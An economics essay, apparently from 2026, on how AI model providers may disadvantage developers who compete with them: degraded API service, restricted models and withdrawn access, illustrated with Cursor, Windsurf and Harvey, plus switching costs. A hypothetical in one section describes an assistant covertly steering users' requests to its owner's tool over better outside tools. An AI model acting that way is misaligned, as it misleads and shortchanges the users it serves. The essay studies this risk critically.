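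Rey and Tirole's *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2006) explains why even a monopolist may need to exclude developers to earn its full profit. Suppose the provider in the example sells through two developers and promises each that the other will get only 25 units. The price would be 50, so each developer would pay up to 1,250. But once the second has signed, the provider can secretly sell 37.5 units to the first. The price then falls to 37.5, so the first developer's units are worth 1,406 but the second's are worth only 938. Developers who foresee this won't pay 1,250. The provider instead sells 33.3 units to each and earns 2,222 in total. It can recover the full 2,500 by selling only its own product or by dealing exclusively with one developer.

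This problem depends on secret contracts, so it matters less for developers who pay published API prices than for large customers who negotiate privately. A rule against price discrimination can therefore raise prices. If the provider must offer everyone the same terms, its first customers can believe its promise not to undercut them, and it can charge them more.

A supplier can also keep selling to its competitors but give them a worse input, a practice economists call sabotage. Economides (1998), in *The incentive for non-price discrimination by an input monopolist*, found that a monopolist with its own downstream product always gains from sabotage, whatever price it charges for the input. In the example, suppose the provider charges one competing developer 20 per unit and each firm decides how much to sell. Poor service raises the developer's costs but brings the provider no revenue.

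| Extra cost to the developer, per unit | Developer's sales | Sales of the provider's own product | Price | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 2,144 |
| 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The provider gives up 400 in payments from the developer but earns 900 more from its own product. It could get the same result openly by raising the input price from 20 to 50, so sabotage is most useful when regulation or competition keeps the input price down. In the telephone industry, which prompted much of this research, regulators limited what local networks could charge long-distance companies. Economides also assumes that the two products are identical, so the provider can replace everything the developer sold. A provider that drove out a legal assistant with no good substitute would lose some of the assistant's customers altogether.

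Evidence from other industries is mixed. In the studies Riordan surveys, cable operators that owned film channels were less likely to carry rival ones, but also sold more subscriptions. Oil refiners charged higher wholesale petrol prices in cities where they competed more with independent stations. Concrete prices, however, tended to fall as cement and concrete makers merged, which suggests savings outweighed any harm from exclusion.

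### Giving competitors weaker service

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Gaston Besanson, April 2026) adapts these ideas to AI. In its model, one provider sells API access to several similar developers and also sells an application of its own. The provider chooses the quality of service, on a scale from 0 to 1, for its own application and for the developers. Quality includes speed, reliability, access to features and the amount of text the AI model can take in at once. Developers decide whether to enter the market, and those that do then choose how much to invest in their products and what to charge.

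The difference between the service the provider gives itself and the service it gives each rival is:

quality gap = (1/γ){α·m·s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the provider's service, not from the developer's own work | 0.6 |
| m | Provider's profit on each sale of its own application | 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 |
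| s_U | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of better service rises | 1 |
| p | What each rival pays for API access | Varies |
| ρ | Probability that a rival is in the market | Varies |
| η | Percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1% | Varies |
| q | Quality of service that each rival gets | Calculated below |

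The first part of the formula measures the customers the provider can win. Better service for its own application attracts people who don't yet use it (the term 1 − s_U), and worse service for a rival drives some of that rival's customers to the provider (the term s). Both effects are worth more when users care a lot about service (high α) and each sale is profitable (high m). The second part, pρη/q, is the API revenue the provider loses when worse service makes rivals leave.

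With the values in the table, and market shares held fixed, the provider gives itself a quality of 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.18. The quality for rivals takes one more step, because q also appears inside the formula. It is the solution to:

q² + 0.026q = pρη

The 0.026 is α·m·s_U·s, the provider's gain from taking customers from a weakened rival. If pρη is 0.02, q is about 0.13, so rivals get service roughly 28% worse than the provider's own. If pρη is 0.04, because rivals pay twice as much or are twice as ready to leave, the formula gives a q slightly above 0.18, and the provider has no motive to discriminate, which is the case once pρη reaches about 0.037.

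Besanson's baseline values for p, ρ and η are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.0375, almost exactly at that threshold. Nobody has measured η for AI developers, and he also tried values from 0.2 to 0.8. In this example, the provider has a clear reason to discriminate at the low end of that range and none at the high end.

A provider may also offer good service while developers are choosing a supplier, then let it get worse once switching has become expensive. Besanson calls this pattern "open early, closed late".

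Such a change is hard to recognise from outside. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other work. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson treats the episode as a question for future research, because a shortage of computing power or a change in how people used the model could have produced the same complaints.

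### Steering users towards the provider's own tools

Many people now ask a general assistant for help and let it choose which tool to use. If the company that runs the assistant also owns some of those tools, it can direct more of the work to them.

Suppose an AI assistant can choose between two equally good tools for preparing a tax return, one made by the assistant's owner and one by an outside developer. The owner earns 50 cents when its own tool does the work and 10 cents in API fees when the outside tool does, so it gains 40 cents from each request diverted to its own tool. If the assistant gives the owner's tool three times the weight of the other, that tool gets 75% of the requests instead of 50%. In Besanson's model, the bias is stronger when the owner's profit margin is higher, users are less attentive and outsiders find the assistant's choices harder to observe.

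Large airlines did something similar with the computer systems they owned, which travel agents used to book flights. Smaller competitors complained of high fees and poor positions on the screen. As Rey and Tirole explain, position mattered because most agents didn't look far down the list. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board tried to require equal treatment but let the airlines keep the systems. The airlines later sold them, and the government let the rules lapse.

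Such a bias can be harder to detect in an AI assistant, because a user who sees only the finished tax return doesn't know which tools the assistant passed over. Preferring the owner's tool isn't always harmful, since that tool may work more reliably with the assistant or already have the user's permission to read the necessary files. The bias becomes a problem when the assistant chooses the owner's tool over one that would have done better.

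### Keeping the strongest model for selected partners

A provider can also give some customers a better model than others can buy. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic said it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

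Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for safety reasons. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and attackers could have used it too. The restriction gave defenders time to find and repair the flaws first. Willison, an independent software developer, noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He expected other models to have similar abilities before long. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

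The restriction also affected competition, whatever Anthropic's motive. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and a start-up competing with them couldn't buy the same model at any price. It could therefore lose a customer even if its own engineers had done better work. If that customer signed a multi-year contract with a rival, the loss would outlast the restriction. Anthropic could also gain directly, since it now has its own security app, listed alongside *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

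Besanson describes such arrangements with two numbers, τ and κ. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the restricted model and the best one on general sale, divided by the ability of the restricted model. If the two models score 80 and 56 on a test, τ is 24 ÷ 80, or 0.3. κ is the share of paying customers without access. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95. By his own definition κ should be higher, because Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and only about 50 organisations had access at first.

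In his model, the provider gains more from exclusion as either number rises. But in his proof that a higher κ is always profitable, he counts the customers who move to the provider's application and leaves out the money that excluded developers would have paid for the restricted model. That omission is large for a company that earns most of its revenue from selling access to models.

Whether a restriction benefits society is a separate question. If an open release would cause $10 billion of expected damage and restricting access would prevent 30% of it, the restriction benefits society only if excluded companies and their customers lose less than $3 billion. Nobody has published figures like these for Mythos Preview. Besanson's proposal for "neutral inference" would presume that a restriction is legitimate if the provider publishes its reasons, doesn't exclude competitors with a comparable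 need, and sets out a path to wider release. He judged that Anthropic met these conditions in April, partly because Google and Microsoft were partners. Their inclusion is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to hold back rival model providers, but it doesn't help a small security company.

Anthropic widened access quickly, adding about 150 organisations on 2 June. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September versions as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos, whose safeguards are designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted-access programmes. Most developers can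 therefore use the same underlying model. Companies in those two fields that don't have approval are still at a competitive disadvantage, though security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

Anthropic gave up most of the exclusivity within two months, which fits the safety explanation better than a plan to keep competitors out. But even a short head start can be valuable in a fast-moving market.

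### How Besanson rated four companies

Besanson used public information up to April 2026 to compare how strongly four companies might be tempted to discriminate.

| Company and market | Estimated quality gap | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.27 | Highest of the four companies |
| OpenAI | 0.20 | Elevated |
| Microsoft | None given | Strong ability to discriminate, restrained in practice |
| Anthropic, consumer chatbot | About 0.02 | Low |
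| Anthropic, coding tools | None given | Elevated |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | None given | Restricted access, with safety conditions met |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements of how the companies treat their customers. Besanson assigned several of the inputs himself, including how much each company's service matters to developers and how hard it is for them to switch. He found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over competing tools that use its models.

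The reasoning behind the ratings is plausible. Many of Google's products, including its search engine, browser and office software, could gain from a rival's difficulties. OpenAI earned about two thirds of its revenue from ChatGPT and one third from its API, whereas Anthropic earned about 80% from businesses and API customers, so Anthropic had more to lose by driving developers away. Microsoft had opened Copilot to Anthropic's models, although Besanson's description of Microsoft as having no foundation model of its own is out of date.

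The numbers are less reliable. Besanson says readers can reproduce the gaps by putting his inputs into the formula, but he doesn't give the market shares they would need. Even if we choose the shares that maximise the gap and ignore lost API revenue, his inputs give at most 0.16 for Google and 0.19 for OpenAI, and both published figures are higher. He also scores each company on how many competing products it owns and describes this as one of the main influences on the ranking, but the formula doesn't include that score. The table is therefore best read as an informed opinion about where to look for discrimination.

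### What the model leaves out

Besanson's model has only one provider. In reality, a developer that gets poor service from OpenAI can turn to Anthropic or Google, and its customers can move to products that run on those companies' models. Besanson includes both possibilities in η, the readiness of rivals to leave, but doesn't model how competing providers would respond. He acknowledges that software for moving requests between providers weakens the incentive to discriminate.

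The developers in his analysis also have few ways to retaliate. They can't move half their requests to another provider as a warning or start training their own models. They pay a flat fee for API access, so the provider loses revenue only if they leave. Under real contracts, developers pay by the token, so the provider loses revenue as soon as a developer's customers start to leave.

Suppose a provider earns $8 a month from each user of its own application and $5 a month in API profit from each user of a competing application built on its models. If it gives the competitor poor service and 100 users leave, it loses $500 a month in API profit. If 70 of them switch to the provider's application, it gains $560, more than it lost. If only 40 switch, because the others choose products built on a different company's models, it gains $320 and loses money overall. The provider profits only if at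 least 63 of the 100 switch to its application.

Whether sabotage is profitable also depends on how firms compete. Mandy and Sappington (2007), in *Incentives for sabotage in vertically related industries*, compared markets where firms choose how much to sell, as in Economides' analysis, with markets where they choose their prices, as in Besanson's. Sabotage that raised a competitor's costs was typically profitable in both. Sabotage that made a competitor's product less attractive was often profitable when firms chose quantities but not when they chose prices, probably because a developer with a worse product cuts its price to keep customers, which forces the provider to cut its own. Besanson's derivation leaves out this response, so it probably overstates the gain from poor service.

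Sabotaging customers could still be either profitable or unprofitable for a provider of a particular AI product. Mandy (2000), in *Killing the Goose That May Have Laid the Golden Egg*, concluded that theory alone couldn't settle whether sabotage pays and that the answer depended on industry data.

### How an outsider could detect discrimination

Besanson suggests sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its API at the same time of day, then comparing speed, errors and how much text each can handle. Researchers would repeat the test for several months, in different regions and at different price levels, to separate lasting differences from temporary shortages.

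Anyone comparing model services should look at the slowest responses as well as the typical ones. If 1% of API calls are very slow, someone who asks a single question will rarely notice, but an agent that makes 40 calls to finish a task has about a one in three chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Two services with the same typical speed can therefore feel very different to the users of a coding tool.

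A provider's own application may add instructions, search results or stored answers that API customers don't get, which makes it hard to compare the application fairly with the API. Researchers can include some of these additions in their API requests. But if the application has a tool that no outside developer can use, that difference may itself be the discrimination they are looking for.

To detect biased routing, researchers would need to know which tools an assistant considered and have independent judges rate the results. An assistant that chose its owner's tool for 80% of requests would not necessarily be biased, because that tool might be the best choice 80% of the time. For restricted models, researchers could give the same test to customers with and without access. Two separate clusters of scores would reveal a difference in the models, while slower service alone would produce a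 more gradual spread.

None of these tests can establish intent. An investigator would need the provider's records to tell whether limits like those Google put on Meta's use of Gemini are rationing or discrimination. The records would have to show how much capacity each customer requested and received, and whether the provider's own products took the same cuts. Outages could help measure how much a provider would gain from giving competitors poor service. If its API fails for a day while its own application keeps working, investigators could count how many users of competitors' products move to that application and how many go elsewhere.

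## What happened to the software companies that came to compete with their model suppliers?

Anthropic released Claude Code, its first tool for a particular industry, in February 2025. Windsurf and Cursor already sold coding tools and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. Their histories are the best evidence so far of how model providers treat customers that compete with them, although many details come from unnamed employees and investors who spoke to reporters.

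### Windsurf and the planned sale to OpenAI

In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf could still get some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

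Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the cutoff at a TechCrunch conference that week. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Arthur Mensch, who runs the rival provider Mistral, later cited Windsurf when he warned European customers about relying on closed models. *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports the warning and links the cutoff to Anthropic's development of Claude Code.

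Later events fit Kaplan's explanation better. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a larger competitor to Claude Code than Windsurf was. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, when Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained direct access to Claude, although Cognition also competes with Claude Code.

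### Cursor's main supplier becomes a competitor

Anysphere launched Cursor in March 2023. *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a company history by 鲍 that retells other outlets' reporting, puts Anysphere's revenue at $32 million in the year to January 2025 and about $770 million in the following year. It also repeats an unnamed employee's claim that Cursor's API calls once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue.

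The employee's figure of 40% for Cursor's share of Anthropic's revenue looks too high. Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*. Forty per cent of that is $315 million, which Cursor could hardly have paid in one quarter when its revenue for the whole year was $770 million. The claim is no easier to believe for an earlier period, when Cursor's revenue was $32 million. Cursor could have provided 40% of Anthropic's revenue then only if Anthropic took in less than $80 million or Cursor spent far more than it earned. The employee may have meant only part of Anthropic's business.

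Cursor's dependence on Anthropic is better documented. In August 2025, *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that the company was running up huge Anthropic bills and trying to fix its pricing. OpenAI's GPT-5, available in Cursor on the day of its release, offered an alternative. But OpenAI had its own interests in Cursor, having invested early and once tried to buy it.

Before releasing Claude Code, Anthropic executives privately told Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product, according to 鲍. By February 2026 Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

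Anthropic had a cost advantage because it didn't have to pay the API price for its own model. Suppose a programmer uses tokens that sell for $100 through the API and cost Anthropic $40 to produce. Anthropic could charge a $60 subscription and keep $20, while Cursor would lose $40 at the same price. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Nobody has published Anthropic's cost of serving Claude Code, but the example shows how Cursor could have a gross margin of −23% in the quarter to January 2026 while a supplier with a similar product did well. Palazzolo's *The Power of Defaults*, in The Information, reported that Cursor and other customers were suffering because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held model prices steady.

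Some of Cursor's customers moved to Claude. The research firm YipitData followed 324 people who cancelled Cursor. About 15% paid for Claude directly three months before cancelling, and 39% did six months after. The share subscribing to other coding tools fell from about 20% to 12%. YipitData cautions that these figures don't prove that Claude replaced Cursor, since Claude's popularity was growing anyway. From September 2025 to February 2026, 37.4% of Cursor's paying users in YipitData's panel also paid Anthropic.

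### Cursor trains its own models

Cursor had a lot of money when it decided to reduce its dependence on its model suppliers. In November 2025 it passed $1 billion in annualised revenue and raised $2.3 billion, according to *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup* (Bort, 2025). It already had some models of its own. According to 鲍, its chief executive, Michael Truell, called a meeting on 5 January 2026 that employees described as urgent, and told them the company had to build its own AI.

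Cursor based its new Composer models on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi. Cursor said its own work made up more than 85% of what went into Composer 2.5, released in May. That percentage measures effort, so it can't be used to work out how much of the model's ability came from Kimi.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as it had the previous version. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model might have to delete a feature from an application, and the task would come with the correct code and a test that the rest still worked. When the model called the wrong tool, the trainers inserted text suggesting better tools and taught it from the corrected result. Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks. It did better than both on Cursor's own benchmark at default settings, as one might expect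 from a model trained to work inside Cursor.

Customers also cared about price. In November 2026 Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5, an eighth of what it charged for Claude Opus 5.5. A Cursor engineer told reporters that developers liked the low price and quick responses, especially as AI bills strained their budgets.

### Why Cursor sold itself to SpaceX

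Elon Musk's SpaceX absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In April, SpaceX and Cursor agreed to develop coding models together. SpaceX would either buy Cursor by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (Deutscher, 2026). 鲍, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, divides the $10 billion into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion of free computing.

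Accounts differ on whether Cursor had to sell. 鲍 writes that the company had repeatedly struggled to raise money. But Deutscher cites a CNBC report that Cursor was seeking funds at a valuation above $50 billion just before the agreement, with Nvidia expected to take part. Even with that money, Cursor would have found it hard to match the largest model developers. xAI's capital spending in the previous year was $12.7 billion, more than 16 times Cursor's latest annual revenue.

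SpaceX and Cursor signed a binding takeover agreement in June, days after SpaceX listed on the stock market. Cursor's owners would receive SpaceX shares worth $60 billion, according to SpaceX's filing (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). That was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous November. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, and the acquisition closed on 14 August.

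Cursor (2026) said the main benefit of the deal was computing, because access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX gained a product that programmers already used, and data from it. According to 鲍, Musk said that training on a large amount of Cursor data had improved recent versions of Grok. Claude Code had taken some of Cursor's business, but Cursor's investors still made a very large profit.

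### OpenAI withdraws its models, then changes course

Two weeks after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about 11 weeks, but refused to supply future models, including its forthcoming Astra.

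Whatever OpenAI's motive, the market research firm IDC (2026) noted that withdrawing its models from Cursor would weaken the leading alternative to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, for using those models. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, European law offered Cursor little protection, because its rules on switching cloud services apply only when the customer leaves the provider.

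Programmers using Cursor would have kept partial access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI explained on its help page that they could pay the company directly and connect their own API key to Cursor, or run Codex inside the program. The key would work for chats and agents on the programmer's own computer, but not for Cursor's autocomplete, automatic choice of models, or agents running in the cloud.

The cutoff didn't happen on the proposed date. Cursor's price list still included OpenAI's older models on 23 November, though none from the GPT-6 family. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build two days earlier, according to *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026). The agreement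 covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms, so it's unclear whether SpaceX paid more.

Anthropic never announced that it was cutting Cursor off, although Claude Code competes directly with Cursor. One possible reason is that Anthropic has rented computing from SpaceX since May 2026. The website The State of AI argues that cutting Cursor off would have meant enforcing terms of service against SpaceX. Anthropic has not said this, and the argument is an inference from the contracts, but Anthropic does have an incentive to avoid a dispute because SpaceX can cancel the computing contract.

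### How Cursor now sells its rivals' models

In late November 2026, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Cursor sold these models on less attractive terms than its own.

| | Cursor's own models (Grok and Composer) | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan and $8 monthly plan | Included, with limits | Not available |
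| Individual plans from $30 a month | Included up to a weekly limit | API list price from the first request |
| Team and enterprise plans | Included up to a limit | API list price, usually plus $0.25 per million tokens |

If a programmer on a Cursor team plan gives an agent a job that uses a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, the job costs $6 at list price with Claude Opus 5.5, plus a Cursor surcharge of about 28 cents. With Grok 4.7, the same job costs nothing extra until the programmer reaches the weekly limit, and $2.60 after that. Customers on some older plans keep a monthly allowance for other companies' models.

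Cursor also offers team and enterprise customers a router, software that picks a model for each request. Cursor's *Available models* explains that the router turns off if a customer blocks Grok 4.6, but not if they block either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5. Users don't see which model answered unless their administrator changes a setting. Cursor says the router needs a powerful, inexpensive model, and that it hides the names so that users judge the results on merit. Both reasons are sensible, but Cursor now has an incentive to favour its own models, just as it once had reason to fear its suppliers would favour theirs.

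### Harvey's bill and Canva's new competitor

Harvey had a similar problem with costs but remained independent. Darth Sahara relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about −50% in June. Harvey didn't confirm those figures but said its token traffic had grown twentyfold in a year.

Harvey's margin became positive again after it launched Tenet, its own legal model, in August, though it still used Anthropic's Opus for the hardest work. Bloomberg's source blamed the losses on customers' heavy use, not on any change in how suppliers treated Harvey. Anthropic had introduced Claude for Legal in May, but no public evidence shows that it caused Harvey's losses. By September, Harvey was able to raise $550 million.

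According to 龙, The Information reported on 17 August that Anthropic had built an application that overlapped with the core functions of Canva, which makes a popular design tool. Canva therefore pays a company that is trying to win its users, but the report describes no cutoff, worse service or loss of customers. Canva was also a large business before language models became popular, and it has owned the image-model maker Leonardo.ai since 2024, so it had less to lose than a start-up that depended on Claude for its whole product.

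### Do suppliers keep their best models for themselves?

By the summer of 2026 some investors were warning developers that Anthropic might reserve its most advanced technology for its own products. The Information had counted 13 industry-specific tools from Anthropic by June, including products for finance, law and small businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). Anthropic no longer always told customers before it launched a product that might compete with theirs. It didn't immediately reply to PYMNTS's request for comment.

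Some restrictions are public. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June, according to The Information, it said that a Mythos-class model would perform worse when customers used it to develop their own AI software or hardware. It also deliberately weakened Fable, the version for general sale, on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI refused to supply Astra to Cursor for about three months.

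Anthropic has defended its caution on safety grounds. In an August report on catastrophic risks, it warned that a rival could use distillation to copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The Trump administration had also pressed both companies to release some new models in stages and approve customers one by one. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that it was basically impossible to prevent distillation altogether, so a supplier worried about copying might eventually decide to sell less.

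These restrictions may still favour the suppliers' own products. 龙 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to weaken a model in the same way when they use it in their own applications. A security start-up could therefore get a worse version of Claude than Anthropic uses in its own competing product.

The wider fear, that suppliers would stop selling their best models to competitors altogether, hadn't come true by December. Cursor was selling Claude Fable 5.1 in November, and developers could buy the newer Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic or through three cloud companies. OpenAI called its decision on Cursor "incredibly tough" because it wanted its models to be widely available. Neither company promised in its response that developers would get each new model as soon as its own products did.

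Suppliers would also lose a great deal by withholding models. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, much of it from selling API access. The Information's report added that a company with Anthropic's share of that market could expect a major antitrust investigation if it withheld models from competitors. A supplier might accept the lost revenue and the antitrust risk if its own applications became profitable enough, so developers have reason to watch what each new release includes.

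### Why some companies did better than others

Ramp, a financial technology company that offers corporate cards and expense software, did well while still buying its models. It raised $750 million in June 2026 without having trained a large model of its own, and was considering a full training effort for the first time that September. Karim Atiyeh, its co-founder and chief technology officer, said that doing so would have made "absolutely no sense" a year earlier. The fundraising shows that investors were confident but doesn't establish that Ramp was profitable. Still, Ramp grew without Cursor's or Harvey's urgent need to replace a supplier.

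| Company | Known effect of model costs | Supplier's competing product | Model of its own | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Not public | Claude Code | Some | Lost most direct access to Claude, then regained it under a new owner |
| Cursor | Gross margin of −23% | Claude Code, Codex | Composer, and Grok with SpaceX | Sold for $60 billion |
| Harvey | Gross margin of about −50% | Claude for Legal | Tenet, based on Kimi K3 | Margin recovered |
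| Canva | Not public | Anthropic's design application | Some | No loss of access reported |
| Ramp | Not public | Finance agents, with partial overlap | None on this scale | Raised $750 million |

The share of revenue spent on models probably explains much of the difference. Ramp also earns money from payments on its cards, which don't require a call to a model. Suppose one company spends 60% of its revenue on models and another spends 5%, and usage then doubles while revenue stays the same. The first now spends 120% of its revenue on models and loses money, while the second spends 10% and can absorb the increase. Relying on one supplier for most of that spending adds to the risk, because that supplier's prices then determine whether the product makes money.

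Competition from a supplier's products hurt Cursor's sales, but competition alone didn't lead to a cutoff in any of these cases. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access when OpenAI was expected to buy it, and OpenAI acted against Cursor after SpaceX had bought it. Both suppliers were worried about selling to another model developer. A coding-tool company risks losing a supplier if it sells itself to a model developer, even one that offers it better models or more computing power.

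Data gave Cursor and Harvey a way to respond. Cursor could use data from programmers' work in its editor to train a cheaper model, and that data made the company more valuable to SpaceX. Harvey also built a specialised model, though many of the documents that pass through its product belong to law firms and their clients. The customer-service company Decagon already sends about 80% of its customers' requests to its own models, and Abridge, a medical start-up, is developing a model from Nvidia's open weights.

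The computing a company needs depends on what it wants its model to do. Harvey wanted to handle routine legal questions more cheaply, so it could adapt Kimi K3 and keep buying Opus for difficult cases. Cursor wanted to compete with the best coding models, which took far more computing than it could easily obtain alone. SpaceX offered that computing, but Cursor had to give up its independence to get it.

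An adapted model doesn't make a company fully independent either. Matt Kraning, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, argues that developing one can make a company look independent when it isn't. Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, benefits when start-ups keep buying Claude, but Kraning has a point. Although Harvey can keep using the Kimi weights it has downloaded, it depends on Moonshot or another developer to publish a better base model.

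## How can a downstream developer avoid depending on one provider?

On a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a developer can change models by editing one line of code. Testing whether the product still works takes much longer, and the developer may need to rebuild some parts.

| Part of the product | What a change of model may require |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewording instructions and examples that suited the old model |
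| Tests | Running typical requests again and grading the answers |
| Tool connections | Changing request settings, and checking that the model still picks the right tool and returns the right format |
| Fine-tuning | Training again, because the old tuning doesn't fit the new base model |
| Security approval | Reviewing the new supplier's privacy terms, licence and data locations |
| Staff knowledge | Learning which mistakes the new model tends to make |

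### What switching costs in practice

Providers regularly force developers to do this work by withdrawing old models. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for the changes developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shut down a model. The median change added six lines of code to products that only sent prompts, 63 to those with tools or agents, 155 to those with retrieval and 693 to those with a fine-tuned model. The last figure comes from only 62 cases, and line counts leave out testing and approval.

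Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their changes away from retired models and services after the shutdown date, though some of the products weren't in active use by then. Longer notice helped. Developers missed the date in 89% of changes away from Anthropic's models, where they had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of changes away from an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice. Some products failed without anyone noticing, including an app for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

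The work is more formal at a large company. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how their employer, the customer-service software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint first excluded models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It then dropped two open-weight OpenAI models that couldn't reliably produce the format the product needed. The team graded a sample of answers by hand to see how far it could trust automatic scoring, then compared the remaining models on test questions.

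Verint chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most of the work. It answered questions correctly about six to ten percentage points more often than the old model, though with wide margins of error, and it was faster and cheaper. The old prompt also worked surprisingly well with new models. Qwen needed a few extra examples of the right format, and rewriting the prompt for another candidate brought no clear improvement. By contrast, *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software company Tursio got significantly better results after updating its prompts for GPT-4.1. The paper describes moving prompts safely between models as a skill in its own right.

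Switching may not be worthwhile even if the new model is better and cheaper. Suppose testing and approving a new model costs $60,000 in staff time and would cut the monthly model bill from $20,000 to $16,000. Recovering the cost would take 15 months, so a developer that has to replace its models roughly every 12 months, as Verint does, would not recover it in time.

After a shutdown, the developer has to test a new model anyway, so testing a rival's as well may take little extra work. Yet few developers switch or add providers. Among the changes that named a new model, Kim found that 8% moved to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider.

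### How experience creates lock-in

Xu and colleagues analyse lock-in with a two-period model of three firms. In the first period, an established provider sells access to its foundation model, and a developer adapts it into a product. In the second, a newcomer offers a rival foundation model, and the developer decides whether to switch.

The established provider chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how far its documentation, tools, licence terms and access to weights reduce the work of adapting its model. A closed model with excellent documentation can therefore be fairly open in this sense. The developer's costs are:

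first period = cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)

second period, if it stays = cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

second period, if it switches = cQ₂² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Q is the quality of the finished product, which in this model also equals how much people use it, and c sets the general level of costs. η₁ is the established provider's openness in the first period. η₂ is openness in the second period, when both providers are fully open because neither will face a later competitor.

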